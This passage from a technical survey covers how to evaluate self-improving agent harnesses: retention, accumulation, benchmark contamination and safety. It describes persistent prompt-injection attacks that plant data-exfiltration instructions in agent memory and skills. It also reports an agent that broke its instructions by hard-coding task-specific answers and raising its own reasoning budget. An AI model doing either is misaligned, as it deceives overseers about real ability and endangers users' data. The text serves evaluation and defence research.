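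Li and colleagues also tested self-generated skills with three of the 18 combinations. One session of the agent read the task and wrote skills without solving it. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Agent | No skills | Self-generated skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
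| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-generated skills lowered all three agents' scores by 8 to 12 points. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points for an earlier version of the benchmark.

The transcripts suggest several causes besides badly written skills. In ten of twelve audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the generated skills. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up the time for the task. On a task about converting a 3D model, the agent produced a correct file in the first session while preparing the skill, but it obeyed the instruction not to solve the task and left the file in a temporary folder.

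Other skills stated errors as fact. A skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object gave the units as millimetres, and the agent in the next session submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Even this error is debatable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the grader to also accept answers that assume millimetres.

The audit doesn't fully explain the losses. An unopened skill shouldn't lower the score, yet Codex lost 11 points. The auditors picked extreme cases, so agents may have opened the skills more often in the other runs, and bad advice in the skills may have lowered some of those scores.

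*SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agent in this test writes the skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately, so the result doesn't measure whether it can prepare reusable skills for tasks it hasn't seen. The agent also has no failed attempts to learn from when it writes the skills. In the crossed study, where improvers read transcripts first, Opus 4.6 raised its own SkillsBench score from 25.6% to 30.2%.

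More recent results support the idea that feedback makes the difference. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench with skills from an automatic optimizer, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for self-generated ones. With so few tasks, the lead over the human-written skills could be luck, but the gain over no skills is probably real. The optimized skills are specific to their tasks, so the scores don't measure how well the skills would work on other tasks.

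### Testing a single instruction

To find out why an instruction did or didn't help, a tester needs to know whether the agent loaded it, whether the agent followed it, whether following it improved the result, and how the agent performs without it.

Loading is the easiest to measure, because the transcript records which files the agent opened. It also allows a useful correction. If a fraction $q$ of runs open a skill, and a skill that stays closed has no effect, then

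$$\text{lift} = q\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the average effect in the runs that open it. Medical researchers make the same correction when some patients in a trial don't take the drug.

With the human-written skills in SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90.4% of runs in Gemini CLI, Google's own harness, and gained 24.8 points, so $\delta = 24.8/0.904$, or about 27 points. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, it opened one in only 54.0% of runs and gained 19.0 points, so $\delta$ is about 35 points. The skills seem to have helped at least as much in OpenHands once the model had opened them. When it didn't open them, it succeeded in about 34% of runs, almost exactly its rate without skills. A smaller gain in OpenHands therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an improver wrote worse skills. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have opened skills mainly on tasks where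 they were useful.

It is harder to tell whether the agent followed an instruction. A judge model can compare the transcript with a checklist, but a program is more reliable when the instruction concerns something countable, such as the number of full test suite runs. A high success rate among runs that followed the instruction doesn't prove that the instruction helped, because an agent that is doing well may find instructions easier to follow.

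A fair test of the effect has to compare runs with and without the instruction. For an instruction $i$ in a finished harness $H$, its contribution is

$$c_i = J(f,H) - J(f,H\setminus i),$$

where $H\setminus i$ is the same harness with the instruction removed. Gloaguen and colleagues did this with whole sections of the generated files. When they removed the advice on testing, GPT-5.2's success rate showed no significant change, but its cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench. That section was making the agent do extra work with no clear return.

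A contribution near zero can also mean that the harness contains the same information elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The generated files contained useful information, but the agents could usually find it without them. If two instructions duplicate each other, removing either one may change nothing, so a tester should also remove them together. Replacing the instruction with irrelevant text of the same length would show whether prompt length alone has an effect.

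A tester can combine these measurements with the crossed design by running the new harness three ways for each pair of improver and task agent: as it is, with the instruction removed, and with the instruction placed directly in the prompt. If success rises only when the instruction is in the prompt, the advice is good and the agent fails to load it. If the agent has the text and doesn't follow it, a different task agent may still benefit. If several task agents follow it and none improves, the improver has written advice that is wrong or unnecessary. Khatri estimates that detecting a ten-point effect with reasonable reliability takes about 120 to 200 tasks, and that adding tasks helps more than repeating the same ones. Testing every line of a long instruction file this way would take a very large number of runs, so a tester would probably start with whole sections and divide only those that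 make a difference.

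## Whether gains last, accumulate and leave safeguards intact

Most of the tests so far compare a harness before and after a single search. Evaluating an agent that keeps editing its harness for months requires three more measurements. Retention measures whether the agent still solves the tasks it solved before. Accumulation measures whether each round of changes adds to the earlier ones. Improvement of the improver measures whether the changed agent makes better changes than the original did. An agent could do well on the first two without getting better at editing its harness.

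### Measuring what an agent has lost

Suppose Magpie, the bug-fixing agent, works on web projects in January, data-processing projects in February and mobile apps in March, editing its harness throughout. Its makers save the harness at the end of each month. They also keep fixed sets of test bugs, with 30 from web projects, 20 from data-processing projects and 20 from mobile apps, and have Magpie attempt each bug ten times. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

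| Harness saved in | Web bugs | Data bugs | Mobile bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | | |
| February | 55 | 50 | |
| March | 48 | 52 | 45 |

By March, Magpie has lost 12 points on web bugs and gained two on data bugs. Backward transfer averages such changes over all the earlier groups of tasks. Let $a_i$ be the score on group $i$ when the agent first met it, $b_i$ the score with the latest harness, and $w_i$ the group's share of all the earlier tasks. Then

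$$\text{backward transfer} = \sum_i w_i\,(b_i-a_i).$$

Web bugs make up 30 of Magpie's 50 earlier tasks, so the weighted average is $0.6\times(-12)+0.4\times 2 = -6.4$ points. The mobile bugs don't count yet because only one version of Magpie has attempted them. A negative value means the agent has got worse at earlier tasks.

An agent that edits its own harness can get worse at tasks it used to handle. Researchers call this forgetting, although the model's weights haven't changed and the old harness is still on disk. The agent may be applying a rule written for mobile apps to web projects, or struggling to find the one useful skill among forty new ones. Developers can undo the loss by restoring the old harness, but they would also lose any improvements made since.

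### When someone else enlarges the harness

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, September 2026) measures backward transfer while a harness grows. Its tasks come from EnterpriseOps-Gym, which simulates office systems, and Agents' Last Exam, a varied set of computer jobs. The harness starts with the tools, skills and specialist helper agents that these tasks need most often, and receives the rest over three to six stages. Each task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available. The benchmark has 17 of these sequences, called streams, with a total of 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents. By the last stage of a tool stream, an average of 89% of the available tools are irrelevant to a given task.

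In deployment mode, a fresh agent attempts the new and old tasks at each stage and carries nothing over to the next. This tests growth that comes from someone else, such as a company adding tools to its catalogue. Because the agent didn't make the changes, a drop in performance in this mode isn't evidence about the quality of its own edits.

Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* page gives 34.7% as the worst loss, which occurred on Agents' Last Exam as the pool of specialist agents grew. The worst losses for tools and skills were 5.3% and 4.0%. The 34.7% must be a relative loss, not percentage points, because Codex solved only 5.3% of Agents' Last Exam tasks even when it received exactly the specialists each task required. If the figure refers to solved tasks, losing about a third of them means losing only one or two tasks per run. An overview chart gives a larger drop of 46.4% for agents,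 so the exact size is unclear.

To explain the forgetting on the office tasks, Ke and colleagues compared which specialists the lead agent called before and after the pool grew. In most cases where the agent failed a task it had once solved, it had stopped calling some of the old specialists that the task still required, rather than calling irrelevant new ones.

A larger set of tools can also help. The agent succeeded on 30.2% of the office tasks with the full catalogue of tools, compared with 26.0% with only the tools annotated as necessary. The annotations may have left out tools that were useful but not strictly required.

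A second mode is closer to self-improvement, because the agent may store memories, revise its prompt or edit its code between stages. In this mode, better retention sometimes came with worse learning. Two methods, GEPA and Meta-Harness, had positive backward transfer as the tools grew. But on Agents' Last Exam, learning at each stage made them worse at that stage's new tasks, by 28.5% for GEPA and 11.1% for Meta-Harness. Success rates there were only about 11%, so these percentages also depend on a few tasks.

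To isolate the effect of an agent's own edits, a tester could keep the supplied tools constant, save the harness after every round and rerun the early tasks with the last version. VeRO already saves the necessary snapshots. The tester could also remove a tool partway through, which *EvoHarnessBench* never does. Companies retire software, and an agent whose notes still mention a retired tool can go looking for it.

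### Doing the same job for less

An agent that already solves a task can still learn to solve it using fewer tokens. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures success and token use over sequences of five tasks, which involve web browsing and work on a local computer. In one kind of sequence, the agent does the same task three times and then two variants with, for example, a different file name or search target. In another, three unrelated tasks come between the first attempt and the last, to test whether the agent retains what it learned.

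The table gives the results for twelve easy tasks, with token use in thousands per attempt and the success rate over the whole sequence.

| Agent | First attempt | Third attempt | First variant | Second variant | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0 |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7 |
| Hermes | 356 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0 |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7 |
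| Codex | 129 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0 |

Jiang and colleagues single out GenericAgent as really learning, because its token use fell by 68% over the three identical attempts. OpenClaw's use fell by 41% in this table, although they say it barely fell. On the second variant, OpenClaw's use was 53% below its first attempt, compared with 30% for GenericAgent. The variants are the better test, since an agent can repeat an identical task with few tokens by storing the answer. By that standard, OpenClaw learned more than GenericAgent here, although it still used far more tokens. Codex's use fell little, but it was also the lowest to begin with.

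These comparisons are rough because Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and the other agents on Claude Opus 4.6, and only Hermes, Claude Code and Codex had a 15-minute time limit. A fall in token use also doesn't by itself show improvement, because an agent can save tokens by no longer checking its work.

EverMind's *EvoAgentBench* covers less time but makes a cleaner comparison. An agent attempts a set of training tasks, a learning method turns the records of those attempts into skills or a better prompt, and the agent then attempts related tasks that were not in the training set. The result is the score with the learned material minus the score without it. The benchmark covers 80 combinations of two agents, two model sizes, four learning methods and five fields of work.

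In *EvoAgentBench*, the learned material raised the score in 42 cases, lowered it in 35 and left it unchanged in three. It lowered the score in 13 of the 16 mathematics cases. EverMind attributes this to different branches of mathematics sharing words such as "triangle" or "vertex", so that a search of the stored skills finds one for the wrong method and the agent follows it. The largest gain, 40 points on software bugs, comes from a test set of only 26 tasks. *EvoAgentBench* compares one score from before learning with one from after, and doesn't return to the training tasks later. It therefore measures whether experience carries over to related work, but not whether gains last or accumulate.

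### Whether each round builds on the last

If the tester always reports the best score so far, five unrelated attempts can produce the same rising curve as five rounds that build on each other. A fair check compares two ways of using the same budget. In one, each round starts from the previous round's harness. In the other, five separate one-round searches all start from the seed harness. The tester chooses the best version from each group by the same rule and runs both on new tasks. If the chained version doesn't score higher, building on earlier rounds gave no advantage over starting fresh. Several improvers in *Evo-Bench* reached their best version early, which suggests that long chains don't always help.

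*EvoHarnessBench* provides a little direct evidence that learning in stages can lower performance. The best skill-learning method it tested reached 23.6% when it learned from all its experience at once and 22.1% when it learned from the same experience stage by stage, a difference of only about two tasks out of 148.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) is the best-known attempt to make changes accumulate. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results instead. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, has that agent add a feature to its own code, and scores the new version on a coding benchmark. Because the archive keeps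 earlier agents, the search can return to one that looked unpromising and continue from there.

The design assumes that a better coder is also a better self-improver, since editing one's own code is a coding task. *Hyperagents* identifies this assumption as a limitation. People write the step that decides what the agent should change, and that step stays fixed, so better coding leads to better self-modification only to the extent that the two skills are correlated.

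The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system, tests this assumption. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that it found a mismatch between an agent's current benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. A high-scoring agent can produce weaker descendants than a lower-scoring one. The system therefore evaluates an agent by its clade metaproductivity, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes as the performance of a parent and all its descendants.

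Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks, and its three descendants solve 48, 51 and 49. Agent B solves 42, and its descendants solve 47, 55 and 60. A search that compares only the two agents' own scores would continue from A. But A's clade, meaning A and its descendants, has solved 198 of 400 tasks, or 49.5%, while B's has solved 204, or 51%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random plausible success rate for each clade and expands the clade with the higher draw, a method called Thompson sampling. With these numbers, it would choose B about two times in three. A clade with few results has a wider range of plausible rates, so the method still picks it occasionally.

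Part of the mismatch could be due to luck. An agent picked for its top score was probably somewhat lucky, so its children will tend to score lower even if their code is just as good. To rule this out, a tester would have to rescore the parents on fresh tasks before comparing them with their children.

Clade performance is also a better guide to where to search than to how well an agent edits, because it includes the performance level that the descendants inherited. If A had started at 70% and its descendants had stayed there, A's clade would beat B's even though A's line had not improved. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that work in this tradition has concentrated on the archive and the choice of parent and has neglected the edit itself. In earlier systems, each edit typically responds to one agent's failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine instead gives the editing agent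 comparisons across tasks and family lines.

### Giving both improvers the same job

The direct test of an improver compares how much its old and new versions improve another agent, as when the old and new Magpie both worked on the spreadsheet agent. Suppose each version now gets a copy of a harness that neither has seen, for an agent that sorts insurance claims and scores 30%. With the same model, records and budget, the original Magpie raises the score to 40% and the changed one raises it to 41%. Magpie has barely become better at improving agents, even if it has become much better at fixing bugs.

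The harness needs to be unfamiliar. If Magpie had already worked on the claims agent, its memory might contain the edits that helped, and it could reach 41% by copying them. Using several harnesses would be better still, since an improver may be good at adding missing tools but poor at shortening a bloated prompt. *Hyperagents* used a similar design when it moved its revised improvers to a new kind of task.

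The test is expensive because searches vary so much. If single searches have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, detecting a true difference of $d$ points with 80% probability takes about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

searches with each improver. For $\sigma=4$ and $d=5$, that is ten searches each. For a difference of one point it is about 250. At the prices in *Evo-Bench*, where a search by the strongest improver cost more than $500, few testers could afford to confirm the smaller difference.

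A small difference could still matter in forecasts of recursive self-improvement. If every generation increased the lift by a tenth, from 10 points to 11 and then to 12.1, the lift would nearly double in seven generations. But that requires each new improver to gain by the same proportion, on harnesses that still have enough faults to fix, and one comparison between two generations can't establish such a trend.

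### Content that stays in the harness

The features that let an agent keep its gains also let it keep harmful instructions. Suppose a compromised tool returns a result with a hidden instruction to send customer data to an outside address, and the agent copies that instruction into its notes. A week later, a user makes a harmless request for a software update, the harness loads the notes, and the agent follows the instruction. The tool result that contained the instruction is no longer in the conversation.

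*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 328 cases in seven widely used harnesses. In each case, an attacker plants content that a harmless request later activates. The case specifies how the content gets in, where the harness stores it, what boundary it has to survive (such as the end of a session), which request activates it, and what counts as a violation. Storage locations include memory, skills, tools, session summaries and files that agents share. In 36 cases, the content moves from memory into a skill, a route that a self-improving agent opens whenever it turns its notes into a procedure.

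*HarnessSafe* scores each run by how far the attack gets: 100 if the agent never touches the planted content, 40 if the content survives into a later session and the agent uses it there, 20 if the agent attempts the harmful action without evidence of success, and 10 or 0 if a violation occurs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex. Within Claude Code, the average ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model. The configuration with the highest overall score was the worst at containing tampered skills.

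These averages can hide how often attacks succeed. Suppose one agent always lets planted content influence its notes but never carries it into a later session, and so scores 60 on every attack. Another stops 60% of attacks at once and falls completely for the other 40%. Both average 60, but a company would much prefer the first, so a benchmark has to report the share of attacks that succeed alongside the average.

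*HarnessSafe* compares finished products under attack, not one agent's safety before and after it edits itself. A tester could use it to make that comparison by running the same cases on the seed harness and the changed one, with the same model. Running whole cases can catch problems that inspecting each edit could miss, because parts of a harness can be harmless separately and unsafe together, according to *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026). For example, a note that holds a customer's address is fine until a later round adds a tool that posts text online.

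### Safe when tested, unsafe later

An agent can also weaken its safeguards without an attacker, by making itself more efficient. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *HarnessSafe*) studied this with small programs that check permissions before they act. Language models repeatedly rewrote these programs, which were correct at the start, to lower their running cost. A separate record of each program's effects showed whether it had done something unauthorized or failed to do permitted work.

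A rewrite that is safe at first can become unsafe when the service it uses changes. In one example, the original program checks the current permission before every action. To reduce the number of checks, the rewrite stores the result and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This works at first and passes every test. Then the service introduces delegated permissions, which someone further up the chain of delegation can withdraw without changing the token's version number. The rewrite keeps acting on the stored result after a permission is withdrawn, while the original still works correctly.

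After a change of this sort, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended instead to fail by not doing permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The stronger model may have produced more unsafe programs because it found more aggressive savings, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

A second experiment kept programs in an archive and used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions to choose parents and update the archive. In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because it relied on scores from before the rules changed, even though the archive already held a correct program each time. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the archived programs under the new rules, the system selected a correct one in all 48 histories. Tests with new combinations of events still found unsafe behaviour in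 a few of those histories, so rescoring can miss faults that its tests don't cover.

When Zhang and colleagues rechecked and updated the score of only the parent program for the next edit, the number of unsafe programs in use didn't fall. Rechecking the program about to run removed unsafe programs from use on the original tests, even when the parent was still unsafe.

Rejecting bad edits can also leave a failure in place. Many systems keep the current version if no candidate passes. If that version is unsafe, the system detects the fault, rejects every proposed repair and keeps running the faulty program. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with one that returns to the original program, using identical proposals for both. Returning to the original solved the problem in all 14 cases. The original won't always be safe either, so they recommend rerunning the current tests on any older version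 before restoring it, and pausing if none passes.

Repairs also worked better when they started from the original code rather than the failed code. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed code, compared with one after six rounds of editing the original. Most of the gap came from one model, Qwen3 Coder. Still, this is a good reason to keep the seed harness, since a damaged version may be a poor base for its own repair.

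With the full set of tests from the start, the final programs were all correct and still cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure leaves out the cost of testing, which the savings cover only if a program is used repeatedly. The experiments started with correct programs and didn't change the models that wrote the edits, so they don't cover an agent that rewrites its own way of editing.

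### Permissions, refusals and cost

Many of these changes would have passed a benchmark that scored only success. Suppose a new harness raises the success rate from 60% to 66% over 1,000 jobs, and raises the share of jobs with an unauthorized action from 0.1% to 1%. It completes 60 more jobs, but nine more jobs include an unauthorized action. If each of those nine does as much damage as losing seven completed jobs, the new harness is worse. A company that handles medical records would give violations far more weight than a games studio would, so a benchmark can't set one weight for everyone, but it can report both rates.

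Violations are also too rare for a small test to measure. If an agent commits none in $n$ independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Thirty clean runs are compatible with a rate of nearly 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 300. A test set large enough to measure lift may therefore be far too small to show that permission checks still work. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores whether an agent stays within its permitted boundaries separately from whether it completes the task. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that attacks succeeded at substantial rates in 14 combinations of model and harness that nearly always did their ordinary work well.

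Separate averages for security and functionality can still hide how many solutions meet both requirements. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved a coding agent's harness only to reduce security violations. On unseen tasks, the share of secure solutions rose from 56.7% to 66.7%, but the share that were both secure and working stayed at 46.7%, so the extra secure solutions didn't work. With about 30 tasks, the ten-point rise is only three solutions, but any test of this kind has to count the solutions that meet both requirements.

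Benchmarks need a separate test of refusals because ordinary tasks never require an agent to refuse. An agent whose new instructions tell it to finish every job will score better on legitimate jobs, but it may also help someone steal passwords. In *SafeEvolve* (2026), letting an agent keep updating its skills made it more useful under attack on one benchmark but substantially weakened its handling of malicious requests. The test should include legitimate requests that merely sound suspicious, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything.

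Token use can change a great deal while success hardly changes. *EvoHarnessBench* found that the full catalogue of tools raised success on the office tasks by 4.2 points but nearly tripled token use, so each solved task took 2.4 times as many tokens. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a solved task, as in the break-even calculation for a search. Shah and Kathrotia propose limiting tokens per task and rejecting any harness that does worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. Comparing with the starting harness is a sensible precaution, because a rule that compared each version only with the previous one and allowed a one-point loss each time could let success fall by ten points over ten rounds.

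A lower cost isn't always an improvement either. The stored permission check did save money, and a tester who looked only at cost and success rate would have recommended it.

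## Contamination through training data and through the harness

A harness can also score well because information about the test reached the model or the harness beforehand. Benchmark designers have long worried about test tasks appearing in training data. An agent that edits its own harness can also store test information in the notes, prompts and code that every later run loads.

Suppose the calendar bug from the booking site is a test task. The model may have read the maintainers' fix during training. The improver may find a published harness that its author spent weeks tuning on the same bugs. If the bug is also used in the search, the improver may write the name of the faulty function into the instruction file. The company may also try twenty versions of the agent on the same bugs over a year and keep those that solve more.

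| Route | What enters | Where it stays | How it raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training exposure | Test tasks or their solutions | The model's weights | The model recalls part of an answer |
| Borrowed harnesses | Prompts and code that other people tuned to the benchmark | The weights, or the harness if the improver looks them up | The search starts from other people's results on the same tasks |
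| Stored hints | Facts about particular tasks | The harness | Later runs on those tasks read the hint |
| Test reuse | Test scores of earlier versions | The choice of which versions to keep | Versions that suit these tasks, or got lucky on them, survive |

All four can happen without anyone intending it, but researchers also study poisoned benchmarks, where someone deliberately plants misleading or leaked test material.

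### Exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from public Python projects, and AI companies train models on code from such projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models have seen some of the answers and, separately, that many of the tasks have faulty tests.

The first sign of exposure was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, which involves the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of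 the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have revealed them, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

This is good evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so they can account for at most about six points of GPT-5.2's score. Memory may also have helped on tasks that looked ordinary. But a model that can recite a fix when asked for it won't necessarily recall it while working on the bug.

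OpenAI looked for faulty tests by auditing 138 tasks that o3, an older reasoning model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail, such as a function name, that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the description. These percentages apply only to tasks that were hard for o3. About 82 of the audited tasks were faulty, which is 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit.

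Faulty tests like these lower scores, but they also add to the advantage that models get from having trained on the answers. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention, an agent can pass only by guessing the name or by having seen the fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder signs of exposure there, and no model recited a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks, not exposure. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents re-examined these and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30%.

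Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores, because weak tests can accept an incomplete fix. This was the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. In another 23% to 25% of tasks, depending on the review, the tests may reject a correct solution. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%, but the best models reach 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a couple of dozen of them. They could have remembered the fixes, but they could also have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, so the high score alone is only weak evidence of exposure.

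### When exposure cancels out

A before-and-after comparison removes some of the effect of exposure, because both scores come from the same model. Let $B(H)$ be the score the model would get with harness $H$ if it had never seen the tasks, and let $E(H)$ be the points that exposure adds. Then

$$\text{lift} = \big[B(H_T)-B(H_0)\big] + \big[E(H_T)-E(H_0)\big].$$

Exposure cancels out of the lift if it adds the same number of points with both harnesses. For example, an unexposed model might solve 50 of 100 tasks with the seed harness and 56 with the new one. If memorization lets the model solve ten more tasks with each harness, the scores are 60 and 66, and the lift is still six points.

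The measured lift is too high if the new harness helps the model remember fixes from its training data. For example, an instruction to work out which release fixed the bug, and what changed in it, might raise the number of tasks solved from memory from ten to 16. The score would then rise from 60 to 72, and half of that 12-point lift would come from memory.

Exposure can also hide a real improvement. Of the six tasks that the new harness makes solvable, the model may have already passed four from memory. Memory then adds only six tasks to the new score of 62, and a real gain of six points looks like a gain of two. Something similar may happen on Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues found no average gain on unseen tasks there, and they mention that developers may already have optimized their models for this benchmark in training. If so, a better harness would add less to the score.

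Subtracting the seed score doesn't correct for the improver's exposure to the tasks in training. If the improver's model remembers a fix and writes it into a skill, the seed score doesn't include that fix, so its whole effect counts as lift. This can happen even when the same model is both improver and task agent, because the model might not recall a fix while working on the bug but might recall it when writing advice about the project. Comparing the lifts of two task models is also risky, since one may have seen far more of the tasks in training than the other.

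### An agent that looks up other people's harnesses

*Agentic Harness Engineering* starts its search from a nearly empty harness with one shell tool. The paper explains that if the starting harness were already fitted to the benchmark, nobody could tell whether a gain came from the search or from that harness.

But the system also has two "explore agents" that prepare reading material for the improver during the first round. One studies the source code of the software the harness runs on. The other searches the web and is instructed to collect the Terminal-Bench 2 scores of ten or more leading agents, along with their exact system prompts, tool definitions, settings and code. It is also instructed to find out which techniques raised scores, by how much, and what the leading teams tried without success. It turns its findings into a skill file of 400 to 800 lines, which the improver can use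 from the start and may later revise or delete.

Wang and colleagues disabled this component in their own experiments. They objected that it brings in harnesses already fitted to the test tasks, so a gain might come from retrieval rather than from learning from feedback. The objection is fair if the question is how well an agent improves a harness. The published prompts presumably came out of many runs on the same 89 tasks, and none of those runs count towards the improver's budget.

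A company that only wants a better agent has no reason to ignore published work, and it wouldn't expect a human engineer to ignore it. It should compare the harness the search produces with the best one it could install. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the final harness scored 77.0%, while Codex, the best of three human-built harnesses, scored 71.9%. The search therefore seems to have done more than copy one of them. However, the final harness was the best of ten rounds on the same tasks that produced its score, so some of the five-point lead is probably luck.

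The explorer's contribution is unclear. The score with GPT-5.4 rose by 7.3 points in *Agentic Harness Engineering* and by 2.7 points in Wang and colleagues' version without the explorer. But Wang and colleagues' search also ran for half as many rounds, made one attempt per task in each round instead of two, and used a repaired version of the benchmark. Two otherwise identical searches, one with the explorer and one without, would isolate its effect.

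An agent with web access can find answers as well as harnesses. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", Epoch AI blocks network access while the agent works. It also deletes the part of each project's version history that comes after the bug report, because that part contains the human fix.

Blocking the network doesn't remove what a model learned in training, which may include harnesses that people published for the benchmark. A tester could estimate the effect of this knowledge by asking the improver to write a harness given only the benchmark's name, without web access, tasks or feedback. If that harness scored six points above the seed and a full search reached eight, most of the gain would have come from what the model knew beforehand. Some of this would be ordinary engineering knowledge, so the tester could also ask for a harness for command-line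 work in general, without naming the benchmark. The difference between the two harnesses' scores would show how much naming the benchmark added.

### Hints written into the code

In *Self-Improving Harness Is an Experiment Design Problem*, the developer megadragon9 describes leaving an agent alone for two and a half hours to improve a harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its instructions were to avoid prompt logic tied to a task's text, filenames or expected output, and not to change the model's reasoning budget. The agent violated both instructions by adding two functions that looked for particular tasks and raising the reasoning effort from low to medium.

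One function checked whether the task mentioned a file called `/app/summary.csv` and, if so, added the date ranges the agent would need, such as 6 to 12 August 2025 for "the last 7 days". The other looked for the phrase "overfull hbox", a warning from the typesetting program LaTeX, and added instructions on which file to edit and where to find the permitted synonyms. For any other task, both functions returned nothing.

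Hints like these can raise the score a lot when there are few search tasks. The early experiments used only four or five, so a hint that solved one more task would add 20 points or more. The hints also suit the acceptance rule the developer adopted later, which required a new version to solve at least one more task without failing any the old version had solved. Unlike a general instruction, which can help on some tasks and hurt on others, a hint that appears only for its own task can't hurt the rest.

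Random failures make such a rule favour hints even more. Suppose the current version solves ten tasks, each with 90% reliability. After a harmless edit, the chance of passing all ten again is only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. In one series of experiments, megadragon9's rule rejected 217 candidates for failing a task the baseline had solved, and the developer suspects that only some of these were real regressions. The few candidates that pass this check must also solve a task the baseline failed, and a hard-coded answer does this more reliably than a small general improvement.

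Adding held-out tasks to the acceptance rule doesn't necessarily stop this. In Self-Harness, for example, an edit can pass if it raises the score on the search tasks and leaves the held-out score unchanged, as a hard-coded hint does. Such hints don't inflate the final held-out score, but they gradually fill the harness with useless code.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* also forbids task-specific logic and hard-coded solutions in the improver's instructions. The developer's experience suggests that such a ban needs enforcement. A program can check cheaply for violations by comparing each edit with the search tasks and flagging any unusual filename, date or phrase that appears in both. This check would have caught both functions, though an improver could evade it by paraphrasing. Shah and Kathrotia report that RRSI, the system that weighs gains against extra tokens, uses a language model as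 a critic to reject task-specific rules. A critic can recognise a paraphrase, but it costs money and can make mistakes.

It is sometimes hard to decide what to reject. A note such as "The full test suite takes 20 minutes" is specific to one project, which is legitimate if the agent will keep working on that project. The note becomes contamination when the tester uses the same project to measure how well the agent handles new ones.

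### How a test set wears out

A test set can lose its value even if none of its tasks appear in the harness or the training data. Suppose a company finishes a search, runs the new harness on the test set, dislikes the score and starts another search. By the tenth search, the company has used test scores to help choose its harness, so the test set has become a selection set.

The amount of information that gets out depends on what the company sees. Suppose it learns only whether each new version beats a fixed target. After $k$ answers of yes or no, there are at most $2^k$ harnesses that it could have ended up with. For a test set of $n$ tasks, the average amount by which the chosen harness's score overstates its success rate on similar tasks is then at most

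$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2}{2n}}.$$

With ten answers on the 448 test tasks in *Evo-Bench*, the limit is 8.8 percentage points. This is a worst case, and the usual error would be much smaller. If the company sees the number of solved tasks each time, each answer has 449 possible values instead of two, and the limit rises to 26 points. If it sees which tasks failed, the formula gives no useful limit, because the company can design edits for individual tasks after a few rounds.

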